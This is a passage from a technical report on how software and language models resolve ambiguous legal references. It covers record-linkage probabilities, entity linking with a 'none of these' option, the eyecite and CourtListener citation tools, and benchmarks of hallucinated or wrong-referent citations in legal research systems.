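With thresholds at −5 and 5, the program would make these decisions about a candidate:

| What agrees | Total weight | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only, with no other clues in the article | 0 | 10% | Possible link |
| "Tax", with no date on the article | 3.2 | 50% | Possible link |
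| "Tax" and date | 7.4 | 95% | Link |
| Date but not "tax" | 1.1 | 19% | Possible link |
| "Tax" but not date | −1.1 | 5% | Possible link |
| Neither "tax" nor date | −7.4 | Under 0.1% | Non-link |

If articles always have both clues, the program links 0.5% of the wrong candidates (0.1 × 0.05) and rejects 0.5% of the right ones. It leaves 14% of candidates undecided. By the theorem, no other rule using only these two clues can have error rates this low and leave fewer than 14% undecided.

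The calculation scores each candidate separately, which is a problem when several fit. If three of the ten bills are about taxes, "tax" alone gives each of them a 50% probability, although the article can refer to only one. Binette and Steorts describe the same problem in Newcombe's data, where two different marriages could not have produced the same birth, but the model could not rule that out.

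If exactly one candidate is right and all are equally likely beforehand, the program can instead divide each candidate's ratio by the sum of all the ratios:

P(candidate *i*) = Rᵢ / (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀)

Each of the three tax bills then has a probability of 9 / (3 × 9 + 7 × 1/9), or about 32%. The word "tax" narrows the ten candidates to three but doesn't help choose among them. If one of the three is the only candidate that agrees on the date, its probability rises to about 99%.

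The candidate bills are rarely equally likely, so the program should first multiply each bill's ratio by that bill's share of past uses of "H.R. 1".

### Overlapping clues and unfamiliar errors

The fields of a legal citation carry overlapping information. A candidate that matches on the Federal Reporter volume will almost always match on the year too, whether or not it is the right case, so the year adds almost no evidence. If a program puts a candidate at 50% after comparing volumes, then treats the matching year as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, it will raise the probability to 95% when it should stay close to 50%.

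Fellegi and Sunter warned that weights lose their meaning as probabilities when fields depend on each other, but they expected the links to remain largely accurate if the records contain enough identifying information. Later work mostly supports this. A 2019 study that Binette and Steorts discuss found that accounting for dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished records poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished them well. A bill number with one or two vague clues distinguishes records poorly.

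Binette and Steorts also report that linkage projects often do not achieve the error rates the model predicts. For a check on the 1990 US census, staff set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of paired records.

The values of m and u also depend on how people made the records. Fellegi and Sunter allowed weights from one project to be reused in another only if the same process generated both sets of records. Winkler reports in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* (2011) that the best values differed significantly between neighbouring areas, mainly because typing errors were more common in some than in others. The 1990 census therefore estimated the values separately for 457 regions. In three of those regions, the number of pairs needing review jumped because two typists had found a way to skip the checks on birth year, which made age useless for comparing their records.

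The change is larger when a language model writes the citation. A typist who miscopies a citation usually gets only a digit or two wrong, so the rest still identifies the intended case. In a model's citation, such as the Grand Jury Subpoenas one, the court and year may agree with a wrong number only because the model generated them to fit it. Weights estimated from human typing would count that agreement as strong evidence for the wrong case.

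To estimate m and u for such citations, researchers would need a sample in which they know the intended case, perhaps from prompts that ask for a particular decision by name. They could not include citations with no intended case, because every candidate for those is a non-match.

### When none of the candidates is right

In entity linking, a program searches a database for a few entries that a mention might refer to, then chooses one or concludes that the right entry isn't there. Researchers often call the second outcome NIL. It differs from a possible link, which leaves open whether two records match.

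To include the "none of these" option in the H.R. 1 calculation, suppose there is a 10% chance that the right bill is missing from the list, which leaves 9% for each of the ten candidates. If the article describes a tax bill and none of the ten is about taxes, each candidate's share falls to 9% × 1/9 = 1%, while the share for "none of these" stays at 10%. The ten candidates now also total 10%, so the probability of "none of these" is 50%. If all ten also disagree with the article on the date, it rises to 95%. Without the option, the ten candidates would get 10% each, and a program that had to choose would pick one of them.

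When Hu and colleagues built their database, they let language models match each new mention to an existing entry, choose "None of the above", which created a new entry, or choose "Unsure". GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini each made the right decision on 99 of 100 test cases, half of which needed a new entry. The smaller GPT-5 nano was right on 86.

The right answer for "H.R. 1" with no Congress specified is "Unsure", because several candidates fit. "None of the above" would be right if the writer meant a bill from a Congress that the database doesn't cover.

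The model can also wrongly answer "none of the above" because the search left out the right entry. Hu and colleagues' system showed the model only five candidates at a time, so the right entry for a name like "Faculty of Law" could easily be missing. In a version that searched only by name, 22% of sampled matches involved something that already had duplicate entries, because earlier searches had missed the existing one. The full system also searches by description to prevent this. With a limit of five, a search for Illinois SB 3368 would leave out at least four of the nine bills with that number.

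Language models tend to pick a candidate even when none is right. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) tested open models on matching names in historical documents to entries in a list. When a single prompt covered both whether any entry fitted and which one, the models leaned towards existing entries. Asking them first whether any entry fitted, and only then which one, made them better at recognising names that had no entry. On a collection where such names were rare, however, the extra question produced too many false "none" answers, and the single prompt worked better. The calculation above would suggest this, since the right answer depends partly on how often the list is incomplete.

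Larger models do not necessarily handle this better. In *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025), one system listed "none" among the candidates and removed those of the wrong type or from an implausible period. It outperformed Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model, on a standard set of historical texts. A similar filter for bills could remove every H.R. 1 introduced after the article's date. But another system in the study used hand-written rules to decide when to answer "none", and its most frequent error on a set of music texts was to answer "none" when the right entry was on the list.

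### Language models as record matchers

Language models can recognise that two differently worded records describe the same thing, which character-by-character comparison often misses. How much this helps depends on the data. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested models on pairs of records from an international sanctions database. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 98.95 out of 100, compared with 91.33 for the database's existing rules. But in *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a language model scored 94.8 on product listings, while a simple rule that counts shared words scored 95.0.

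The two methods in the product test made different mistakes. Of 2,194 pairs, only the rule was right on 67, only the language model was right on 64, and both were wrong on 41. The model did better when the listings had few words in common, but sometimes gave too little weight to an exact match. In legal records, a model that made the same mistake could overlook an identical docket number because the descriptions differ.

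*Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at matching records. The study trained matchers of several designs and sizes on nine datasets, in 1,215 training runs. The larger matchers relied more on shortcuts that failed when the test data differed from the training data. The largest had 8 billion parameters, so the finding may not extend to the biggest commercial models.

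*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tests four programs on matching official summaries of congressional bills to the correct bill among 5,000 texts. Two, fastLink and Splink, use the Fellegi-Sunter model. EnsembleLink, which Dasanaike developed, combines several small language models with character comparisons. The fourth, fuzzylink, has GPT-5.2 label some pairs of summaries and bills, then trains a statistical model on the labels.

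| Program | F1 when every summary has a matching text | F1 when 20% have none |
|---|---|---|
| fastLink | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Splink | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| EnsembleLink | 94.8 | 89.9 |
| fuzzylink | 95.5 | 93.7 |

The near-zero scores don't fairly measure the Fellegi-Sunter model, because the programs had to compare each summary with each text as a single field. At that length, nearly all pairs look equally different character by character. With separate fields for subject, sponsor and date, the programs might have done much better. The high scores don't carry over to bare bill numbers, because a summary contains far more information than "H.R. 1" and often includes the bill's short title. The test also doesn't show how often a wrong match was the same bill from another Congress, which is the error that reused numbers make likely.

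In other tests, Dasanaike measured how often the programs linked a record that had no right match:

| Records to link | fastLink | Splink | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters | 1.8% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Products (one of three tables) | 57.9% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 8.3% |
| People, organizations and places across languages | 88.4% | 88.2% | 33.6% | 28.9% |

Even fuzzylink, which had the lowest rate in every row, linked more than a quarter of the foreign-language names that had no match. Some of the high rates reflect how the study set the thresholds. For every program except fuzzylink, which has its own rule, Dasanaike chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a separate sample. A user who cared more about avoiding false links could set a higher threshold but would miss more true matches.

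### Is their confidence calibrated?

Applying a threshold requires a score, but many language models that match records answer only "yes" or "no". Zhang and colleagues note that researchers can derive a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. A program that keeps only the word can't distinguish a narrow "yes" from a certain one, so it can sort pairs into links and non-links but can't identify possible links.

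When a matcher gives probabilities, researchers can measure its expected calibration error. They group its predictions by probability and, for each group, find the gap between the average probability and the share of predictions that were correct. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a matcher assigns a probability of 90% to every prediction and 80% of them are correct, its error is 0.10.

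*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena et al., 2025) reports calibration errors between 0.004 and 0.055 for RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that was trained for the study to match records. The model was slightly overconfident, and rescaling its scores with a single constant reduced the calibration error by up to 24% without changing its F1 score.

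These averages look good partly because most of the pairs were easy. RoBERTa gave nearly every pair a probability close to 0 or 1, and was usually right. On one set of product listings, the average error was 0.02, but the gap in the worst group of predictions was 0.93. That group probably contained too few pairs to affect the average much. Ambiguous legal references could likewise be a small, badly calibrated group among many easy cases.

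Calibration can also change with the type of record. Dasanaike compared the programs' probabilities before and after adjusting them on a small labelled sample:

| Program and records | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| fastLink, voters | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Splink, voters | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| fuzzylink, voters | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| fuzzylink, names across languages | 0.25 | 0.01 |

On the foreign-language names, fuzzylink's links were right more often than its probabilities suggested. These probabilities come from the statistical model it trains on GPT-5.2's labels, so they don't measure how well GPT-5.2 judges its own answers. The adjustment worked well in both cases, but it requires examples with known answers from the same kind of data. For machine-written citations, that again means knowing which case the language model was supposed to cite.

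A better confidence threshold doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) used two language models to match merchants to database records, and set aside 367 unclear cases for review. The system wrongly concluded that no record matched in 46 of the cases it accepted automatically. Changing the threshold, even to zero, corrected none of these errors, and a person who reviewed only the unclear cases would never have seen them.

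In 31 of the 46 cases, more than one record would have been a correct answer, but the models chose none of them. The study could not establish why. If the same thing happened with "H.R. 1", a system might find several bills with that number and still report that no such bill exists.

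## How do legal citation tools resolve references, and when do they decline?

Legal citation tools mostly follow fixed rules instead of calculating probabilities. When more than one document fits a reference, some tools leave it unlinked or return every match. This prevents some wrong links, but a tool can only detect an ambiguity if its data include the competing documents. The rules work much better on formal citations than on phrases such as "the Act".

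### Finding citations with patterns

Eyecite is a free program that extracts citations from American legal text. CourtListener and Harvard's Caselaw Access Project use it to process millions of documents (Cushman, Dahl and Lissner, 2021).

An opinion can refer to the same case in many ways. Free Law Project (2025) gives the examples "Miranda v. Arizona, 384 U. S. 436", "the Miranda case", "in Miranda" and "id., at 508". Only the first, a full citation, contains the volume, reporter and page.

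Eyecite first searches for patterns, such as a number followed by a known reporter abbreviation and another number. In "Foo v. Bar, 123 U.S. 456 (2016)", it labels 123 as the volume, "U.S." as the reporter and 456 as the page. It then scans the nearby words for the parties' names and the year.

Next, eyecite normalises the reporter, converting variants such as "576 US 644" to the standard "576 U.S. 644". The variants come from Free Law Project's *Reporters Database*, which covers nearly 1,000 American reporters since 1754 and lists when each began and ended. If two reporters share an abbreviation but only one was in print in the year of the citation, eyecite can rule out the other. If the date doesn't resolve the ambiguity, eyecite keeps the citation unless the user has chosen to remove ambiguous ones.

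### Linking short forms to full citations

Eyecite then connects each short form to an earlier full citation. An older copy of its code on Code Maven contains these rules:

| Short form | Example | What eyecite links it to | When eyecite drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short case citation | 531 U.S., at 99 | The earlier case in the same volume of the same reporter | No earlier case fits, or several do and a party's name doesn't narrow them to one |
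| Supra | Bush, supra, at 100 | The earlier case with "Bush" in a party's name | No earlier case fits, or several do |
| Id. | Id., at 101 | The same document as the citation just before it | Eyecite could not link the previous citation, or the page is impossible |

Eyecite treats a page as impossible if it comes before the first page of the opinion or more than 150 pages after it. It also rejects page numbers that start with an asterisk, as in "Id. at *10". Some of these are valid, according to a comment in the code, so eyecite sometimes declines when it could have made a correct link.

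The rule for "Id." can also pick the wrong antecedent, as in this invented passage:

> A landlord must repair a shared staircase. Alder v. Birch, 1 U.S. 200, 204 (1790). Some writers extend the duty to gardens. Moss, The Law of Landlords 210. The tenant need not give notice first. Id. at 212.

A lawyer would take "Id. at 212" to mean page 212 of Moss's book. Eyecite has patterns for cases, statutes and law journals, but not for a book cited like this, so the last citation it found is *Alder*. That opinion starts on page 200, so page 212 passes the page check and Eyecite links "Id." to *Alder*. As a result, the statement about notice appears to come from a court. If the passage had ended with "Id. at 40", the page check would have blocked the link.

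The rule for "supra" has a similar weakness. Eyecite links the reference only when exactly one earlier case matches, so it can link the wrong case if it missed the right one. For example, "Ford, supra" matches any earlier party name that contains "Ford", including "Fordham". If eyecite has found both a Ford case and a Fordham case, it links neither. But if it missed the Ford case, the Fordham case is the only match, and eyecite links the reference to it.

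Errors in resolving short forms can affect later research. *Citation Data Gets Richer* (Dahl, 2020) explains that CourtListener began counting short forms in 2020 to measure how many times each opinion cites another. Matching a short form to the wrong case raises that case's count and lowers the correct one's. Dahl warns that short forms are hard to count correctly but doesn't give an error rate.

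By default, eyecite uses only the text it is given, so it can't match "490 U.S. 730" and "109 S. Ct. 2166" as citations to the same case, *Reid*. Programmers can replace its rules with their own and connect it to a database of cases. For a reference like "Theatre Enterprises at 552", they can look up the case's short name in the database and have eyecite search the text again for that name.

### Four answers from CourtListener

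CourtListener's citation lookup service uses eyecite to read citations, then searches for them in a database. The database had nearly 10 million citations when the service launched, according to Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, and it now has about 18 million. The manual from Free Law Project lists a separate code for each outcome:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
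|---|---|---|
| 200 | The service found the citation | 576 U.S. 644 |
| 404 | The citation has a valid form, but the database has no match | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 400 | The text looks like a citation, but the reporter is unknown | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 300 | The citation matches more than one item | 1 H. 150 |

The service returns a fifth code, 429, for citations it did not look up because the request contained more than 250. A program that checks only for code 404 would wrongly treat these citations as verified.

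The manual gives the example of "1 H. 150", where "H." can stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports. The service expands the citation into "1 Handy 150", "1 Haw. 150" and "1 Hill 150". It finds cases for the first two, *Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye* and *Fell v. Parke*, and returns both with code 300 without choosing between them. In record linkage terms, both are possible links.

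A user can often tell from context which case is meant. If the original sentence mentions a steamboat, *Louis* is more likely, and if it names *Fell v. Parke*, it clearly means that case.

The service's result depends on what is in its database. If the database lacked *Fell v. Parke*, the same lookup would presumably return *Louis* alone with code 200, although the citation would be just as ambiguous. A 404 code doesn't prove that someone made up a citation, because the decision could be real but missing from CourtListener.

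Code 200 doesn't rule out a case name mismatch, because the service matches only the volume, reporter and page. But the response includes the matched case's name, so any software that uses the service, including a language-model agent, can compare that name with the one in the text.

The service doesn't look up statutes, law journals, "id." or "supra". The manual directs users to eyecite for those, but eyecite can link a short form only to something in the same text.

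### Refusing to choose between close matches

*ICJ-Graph* is a database of documents from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between countries. Wannasiwaporn, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *ICJ-Graph*, describe how their software links each mention of a case to the right proceeding. A mention becomes a record of the case's subject, its parties and a year, which the software processes in four steps:

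1. It keeps only cases that were active in the cited year, give or take one year.
2. It looks for an exact match with the subject and parties, after standardising the names.
3. If there is no exact match, it scores how similar each remaining name is. It links the best match if the score is at least 0.90, unless the runner-up also scores at least 0.90 and is within 0.07 of the best.
4. If this doesn't produce a clear match, it repeats steps 2 and 3 with the subject alone. If that fails too, it creates no link.

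Some ICJ cases have almost the same name, such as the ten *Legality of Use of Force* cases that Yugoslavia brought in 1999, each against a different NATO country. The opposing country's name is enough to tell them apart. If a citation omits it, all ten cases would have similar scores, so the runner-up rule should block a link.

These invented scores show how the rule works:

| Best match | Runner-up | Gap | Result |
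|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 | Link |
| 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 | Too close, so no link |
| 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 | Link |
| 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.28 | Best score too low, so no link |

The third row has the smallest gap, but the software still makes a link because the runner-up scores just under 0.90. A rule based only on the gap would reject this link. The scores measure how similar two names are, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean a match has a 90% chance of being right.

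To check the links, the researchers read the source text for a random sample of 250, half of them to cases and half to provisions, such as articles of a treaty. They confirmed all 125 links to provisions but only 109 of the 125 links to cases (87%), for a total of 234 (94%).

The researchers could not verify the other 16 because the text used phrases such as "the 1996 Judgment" without naming a case. The ICJ delivered two judgments in 1996, one in Bosnia's genocide case against Yugoslavia and one in Iran's case against the United States over oil platforms. Some or all of the 16 links may be correct, so 87% is a lower bound for the sample.

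It isn't clear how a phrase without a case name got through a process that matches names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that extracted the citations from the documents, may have supplied the missing name from context or from memory. If so, the model chose a case before the matching began, and the runner-up rule could not have caught a wrong choice because the name would match that case exactly.

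The audit did not measure how many links the software missed. Wannasiwaporn and colleagues designed the software to omit a link rather than risk a wrong one, so it may have missed many. A program that linked only the easiest 1% of citations could do equally well on this kind of audit. To measure missed links, someone would have to read a sample of documents, list every case citation, and count how many have no link.

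### German statutes and the nearest provision

German lawyers often combine several references into one. For example, "§ 2 Abs. 1 Nr. 1, Nr. 7, Abs. 2 UrhG" refers to three parts of section 2 of the Copyright Act: items 1 and 7 of subsection 1, and subsection 2. *Bundesrecht* (Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of the same name that splits such references into separate ones and looks each of them up in a collection of 6,873 federal laws and regulations.

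The library expands "§ 312 f. BGB" to sections 312 and 313 of the Civil Code, because "f." means "and the following one". It leaves "ff." unchanged unless the user specifies a number, because "ff." means "and those following", with no indication of how many.

When a reference is too specific, the library returns the nearest provision it can find. For example, "§ 433 Abs. 1 Satz 99 BGB" cites the ninety-ninth sentence of a subsection that has far fewer, so the library returns the whole subsection with a note that sentence 99 was not found. This is more useful than an empty result, as long as the next program passes the note on to the reader.

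On 2,944 hand-labelled references, the library correctly identified each part of the reference, such as the subsection or the sentence, at least 98.6% of the time. In a second test, on 84,477 spellings of references from court decisions, comparing the raw text found 0.2% of the pairs that refer to the same provision, while comparing normalised references found 99.0%. This test included only simple references to a single provision, so the library may do worse on complicated ones.

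These tests measure how well the library reads references. Darji and colleagues did not test whether it retrieves the right text, because they had no dataset that linked each citation to the exact provision.

The collection also has only one version of each law. For the traffic stop of March 2017 described earlier, the library would return today's rule on blood samples, under which the officer's order would be lawful. It would not add a note that the rule is outdated for that date, because the section exists and the library can only warn users about missing sentences.

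### Rules for "the Act"

Courts often define a short name when they first mention a statute, as in "the Companies Act, 1956 (for brevity, 'the Act')". *Named Entity Recognition in Indian court judgments* (Kalamkar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule that looks for a statute followed by a short name in parentheses, then links later uses of that name to the statute.

The UK's National Archives uses a different rule for the judgments it publishes online. Its software links "the Act" or "this Act" to the closest statute named in the text, as long as that statute is within a certain distance (Conroy, Nemsic and colleagues, 2022, *Finding Case Law*).

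A rule that follows definitions and a rule that picks the closest statute can disagree. Suppose a judgment defines "the Act" as the Companies Act, later mentions the Income Tax Act once, and then cites "section 5 of the Act". The definition rule correctly picks the Companies Act, while the closest-statute rule picks the Income Tax Act. But the definition rule can't help if the judge never defined the term or if the software has only an extract that omits the definition.

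The Indian software also has to match a bare "section 420" to a statute. If the judgment elsewhere links section 420 only to the Indian Penal Code, the software assigns it to the Penal Code. If the judgment links it to several statutes or to none, the software uses the statute from the closest earlier sentence that names one. Eyecite drops a "supra" when several cases fit, but this rule always assigns a statute if the judgment has named one earlier.

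Neither paper reports how often these rules pick the wrong statute. Kalamkar and colleagues' software achieved an F1 score of 91.1 out of 100 for finding names and sorting them into types, but they did not measure whether it links "the Act" to the right law.

### The House's comparison software

A House rule, quoted in Gullickson's *Comparative Prints* (2018), requires an electronic comparison with current law before the House considers a bill that would amend or repeal a statute. The House's Comparative Print Suite produces such comparisons by reading the bill's instructions and applying them to the text of the law.

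Engadget, summarising Politico's report, says the software returns an error when it can't determine where a change belongs. For example, if a bill would replace "30 days" with "60 days" in section 12 of an act, but section 12 doesn't contain "30 days", the software has nowhere to make the change. The words to be struck therefore help check the section number, much as a case name helps check a citation number.

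This check can miss a wrong reference. "30 days" is common in statutes, so a bill that names the wrong section might still produce a comparison without an error message. An instruction to add a new subsection at the end of section 12 doesn't quote any existing words, so the software has less to check. The error message can only stop changes the software can't place, although Engadget's article says it prevents hallucinations from getting into draft bills. A drafter who reads the comparison might still notice that the change is in the wrong law.

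### Identifiers designed to be unique

Several countries and organizations have created identifiers that refer to only one document:

| Scheme | What it identifies | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral citation | A court decision | Gives the year, court and number, as in "[2022] UKSC 25" for the UK Supreme Court |
| European Case Law Identifier (ECLI) | A court decision | Gives the country or organization, court, year and number, as in "ECLI:EU:C:2014:317" |
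| European Legislation Identifier (ELI) | A law | Builds a web address from details such as the type of law, year and number, and can include the date of a version |
| Akoma Ntoso, also known as LegalDocML | Laws, bills, judgments and other legal documents | Marks up the text so that programs can read it, and gives a work and each of its versions separate identifiers |

If news articles gave this kind of identifier for each bill, readers would know which "H.R. 1" an article refers to. ELI and Akoma Ntoso can also distinguish versions, unlike a section number such as "26 U.S.C. § 63". The National Archives' *Find Case Law* provides UK judgments in LegalDocML, with separate fields for the neutral citation, court and date.

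These schemes don't prevent mistakes. One wrong digit can produce a valid citation to the wrong case, since "[2022] UKSC 25" and "[2022] UKSC 26" are different decisions. Software can correct formatting mistakes more easily. For example, the National Archives' software recognises "2021 EWCA.Civ 1308" as "[2021] EWCA Civ 1308" because the court, year and number are all there.

*Detecting Legal Citations in United Kingdom Court Judgments* (Sargeant, Östling and Magnusson, 2025) reports that judges still use informal phrases like "the 2010 Act", although UK courts introduced neutral citations in 2001. Parliament passed many acts in 2010, so a reader has to find the full name earlier in the judgment, even if each act has a unique identifier.

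Informal references are also hard for software to find. Sargeant and colleagues tested several methods on UK judgments in which a legal expert had marked the references to cases and legislation:

| Method | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Best set of fixed patterns | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.6 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained for the task | 93.3 |

The patterns that searched only for legislation were right more than 91% of the time when they marked something, but they found only about 7% of the text that belonged to references. GPT-4.1 found 97% of that text, but more than a third of what it marked was not part of a reference. The patterns were written for this study, so eyecite's might do better, especially on American citations. The test also covers only finding references, not working out which act a phrase like "the 2010 Act" refers to.

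A unique identifier can make a guess look more certain than it is. When the National Archives' software links "this Act" to a statute, it adds a tag with the statute's official identifier. In an example from Conroy and colleagues, the tag for "this Act" contains "1972 c. 68", the identifier of the European Communities Act 1972. The tag for a statute that the judge named in full has the same format, so the identifier doesn't show whether the judge named the statute or the software chose the closest one. A field recording which rule made the link would let programs that read the tags later treat the two cases differently.

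## Do retrieval and automated checking catch wrong referents?

Looking up citations catches most that match no case and most that combine one case's name with another's number. It is much less effective when a citation's details are consistent but identify the wrong document, because that document is real and may even be about the right subject. Databases also have gaps, so automated checkers sometimes reject genuine citations.

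### The nearest text can be from the wrong document

Suppose someone asks an AI system, "What does H.R. 1 do to the standard deduction?", and the system can search the full text of both the 2017 and 2025 tax laws. Such systems usually split documents into short passages, convert the passages and the question into vectors, and retrieve the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Both laws change the standard deduction, so both have passages close to the question, and small differences in wording determine which ranks first. If the system gives the model only the top passage, the model receives text from one law and no sign of the other.

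Unless the developers have set a minimum score, such a search still gives the model a passage when the right document isn't in the collection. That passage comes from another document, often on a similar subject.

*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often retrieved passages come from a document other than the one containing the answer. For a standard system searching 362 documents, the rate was over 95% on questions about non-disclosure agreements. These agreements share most of their wording and differ mainly in details such as names and dates, which a 500-character passage from the middle of an agreement may not include.

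A search that returns 20 passages, one of them from the right agreement, has a 95% mismatch rate, so this rate doesn't mean that 95% of searches missed the right agreement. But the model then has to pick out the one relevant passage from 19 others that look much like it.

Reuter and colleagues had a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters, then attached the summary to every passage from that document. Searches of the documents, which included privacy policies, merger agreements and non-disclosure agreements, then returned far fewer passages from the wrong ones. Developers could label passages from bills with the Congress, number and version in the same way, although the study didn't test legislation. These labels wouldn't identify the right bill for a question that mentions only "H.R. 1", because they would match every bill with that number.

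Finding the right legal code is also easier than finding the right section of it. Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026), in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, used the facts of 12,037 German court cases to search for the provisions the court cited. Their best score for finding the right section, adjusted for passage length, was less than a quarter of their best score for finding the right code.

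### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers have promoted retrieval as a remedy for hallucinated law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI). They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't select them by their results. They ran the test from March to May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

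An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The rates ranged from 17% for Lexis+ AI to 33% for Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was near the lower end, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, and nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinated. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a search.

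One error by Westlaw's tool involved two decisions with the same name. *Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington* was about the interest on clients' money in pooled trust accounts. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled that using the interest for charity was automatically a "taking" of the clients' property. A larger group of the court's judges later overruled the panel on that point, but the tool presented the panel's ruling as the Ninth Circuit's position.

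Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004 with a case about tax court deadlines. The researchers could see which documents the tool had retrieved but not which excerpts the model received, so they couldn't tell whether the excerpts lacked the key information or the model failed to use it.

In another test, the researchers asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. The search may have found the case because its name includes "Luther".

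Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had no reference to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool generated the statement first, then omitted citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law.

The study doesn't give a separate rate for wrong-referent errors. The closest category is "inapplicable authority", which contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 23% of Westlaw's, or about 6% and 8% of all their answers. But this category includes overruled cases as well as sources from the wrong court or statute. Many of the questions also asked about a legal rule without naming a document, so there was no single referent to identify.

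These rates describe the tools as of spring 2024, and Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study. More recent evidence about the commercial tools is largely anecdotal. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender reports that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. Demir mentions an October 2026 court review of filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

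*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tests researcher-built systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models, on questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. With keyword search, GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers about the regulation and 8% of those about the code. The worst combination, which used a small Llama model, did so in 48% of its answers about the regulation.

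When Das and colleagues replaced the keyword search with vector search, GPT-5's rate for the regulation rose from 20% to 36%, while GPT-4's fell from 31% to 20%. The test provides little evidence about wrong referents, because each set of questions concerned a single law and only three of the 317 questions depended on a jurisdiction or date.

### Searching for planted errors

Liu and colleagues measured ChatGPT's error rate and also built LePhantomCite, a benchmark for software that looks for citation errors. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of those excerpts. The other 300 are statements, most of them wrong, that language models wrote about real cases.

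The researchers tested five models on 390 of the excerpts, first without tools and then as agents. Each agent could take up to 30 steps, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching the web or reading an opinion, and it kept a written record of what it had checked. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model.

In the table, recall is the share of errors the model found, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct. The arrows show the change from no tools to an agent with search. All figures are percentages.

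| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2 → 84.4 | 36.9 → 40.8 | 45.2 → 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5 → 66.9 | 25.3 → 16.9 | 32.0 → 27.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5 → 65.0 | 45.9 → 28.9 | 37.4 → 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7 → 55.1 | 14.9 → 21.1 | 20.0 → 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 → 41.1 | 14.6 → 12.0 | 20.7 → 18.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (agent only) | 62.8 | 76.1 | 68.8 |

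Every model found more errors when run as an agent, but three of the five also became less precise. GPT-5 had the highest recall, but about 59% of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code missed more errors, but about three quarters of its warnings were correct, which gave it the highest F1 score. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary briefs than in these excerpts, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false.

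The agents' recall depended heavily on the type of error:

| Agent | Non-existent citation | Case name mismatch | Wrong page | Misquote | Misrepresented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 52.8% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 18.9% | 78.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96.5% | 50.9% | 64.3% | 48.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 26.4% | 42.9% | 51.1% |
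| Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 49.1% | 18.9% | 31.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 93.5% | 83.8% | 3.6% | 71.7% | 66.4% |

All the agents except Qwen3-8B found more than 80% of the case name mismatches, but the planted mismatches were fairly obvious. The researchers replaced a case's name or number with that of a randomly chosen case, and rejected replacement names that were too similar to the original. For example, they changed *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, to *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338. An agent that looks up the number finds *Cinel* and can easily see that the names differ. The benchmark has no mismatches between decisions that share a name, such as the appeals court and Supreme Court decisions in *Reid*.

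The agents also only had to mark the incorrect text, not work out which case the writer meant. An agent would get full credit for flagging the citation that gave "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" the number of an asbestos case, even though the intended case, if there was one, would still be unknown.

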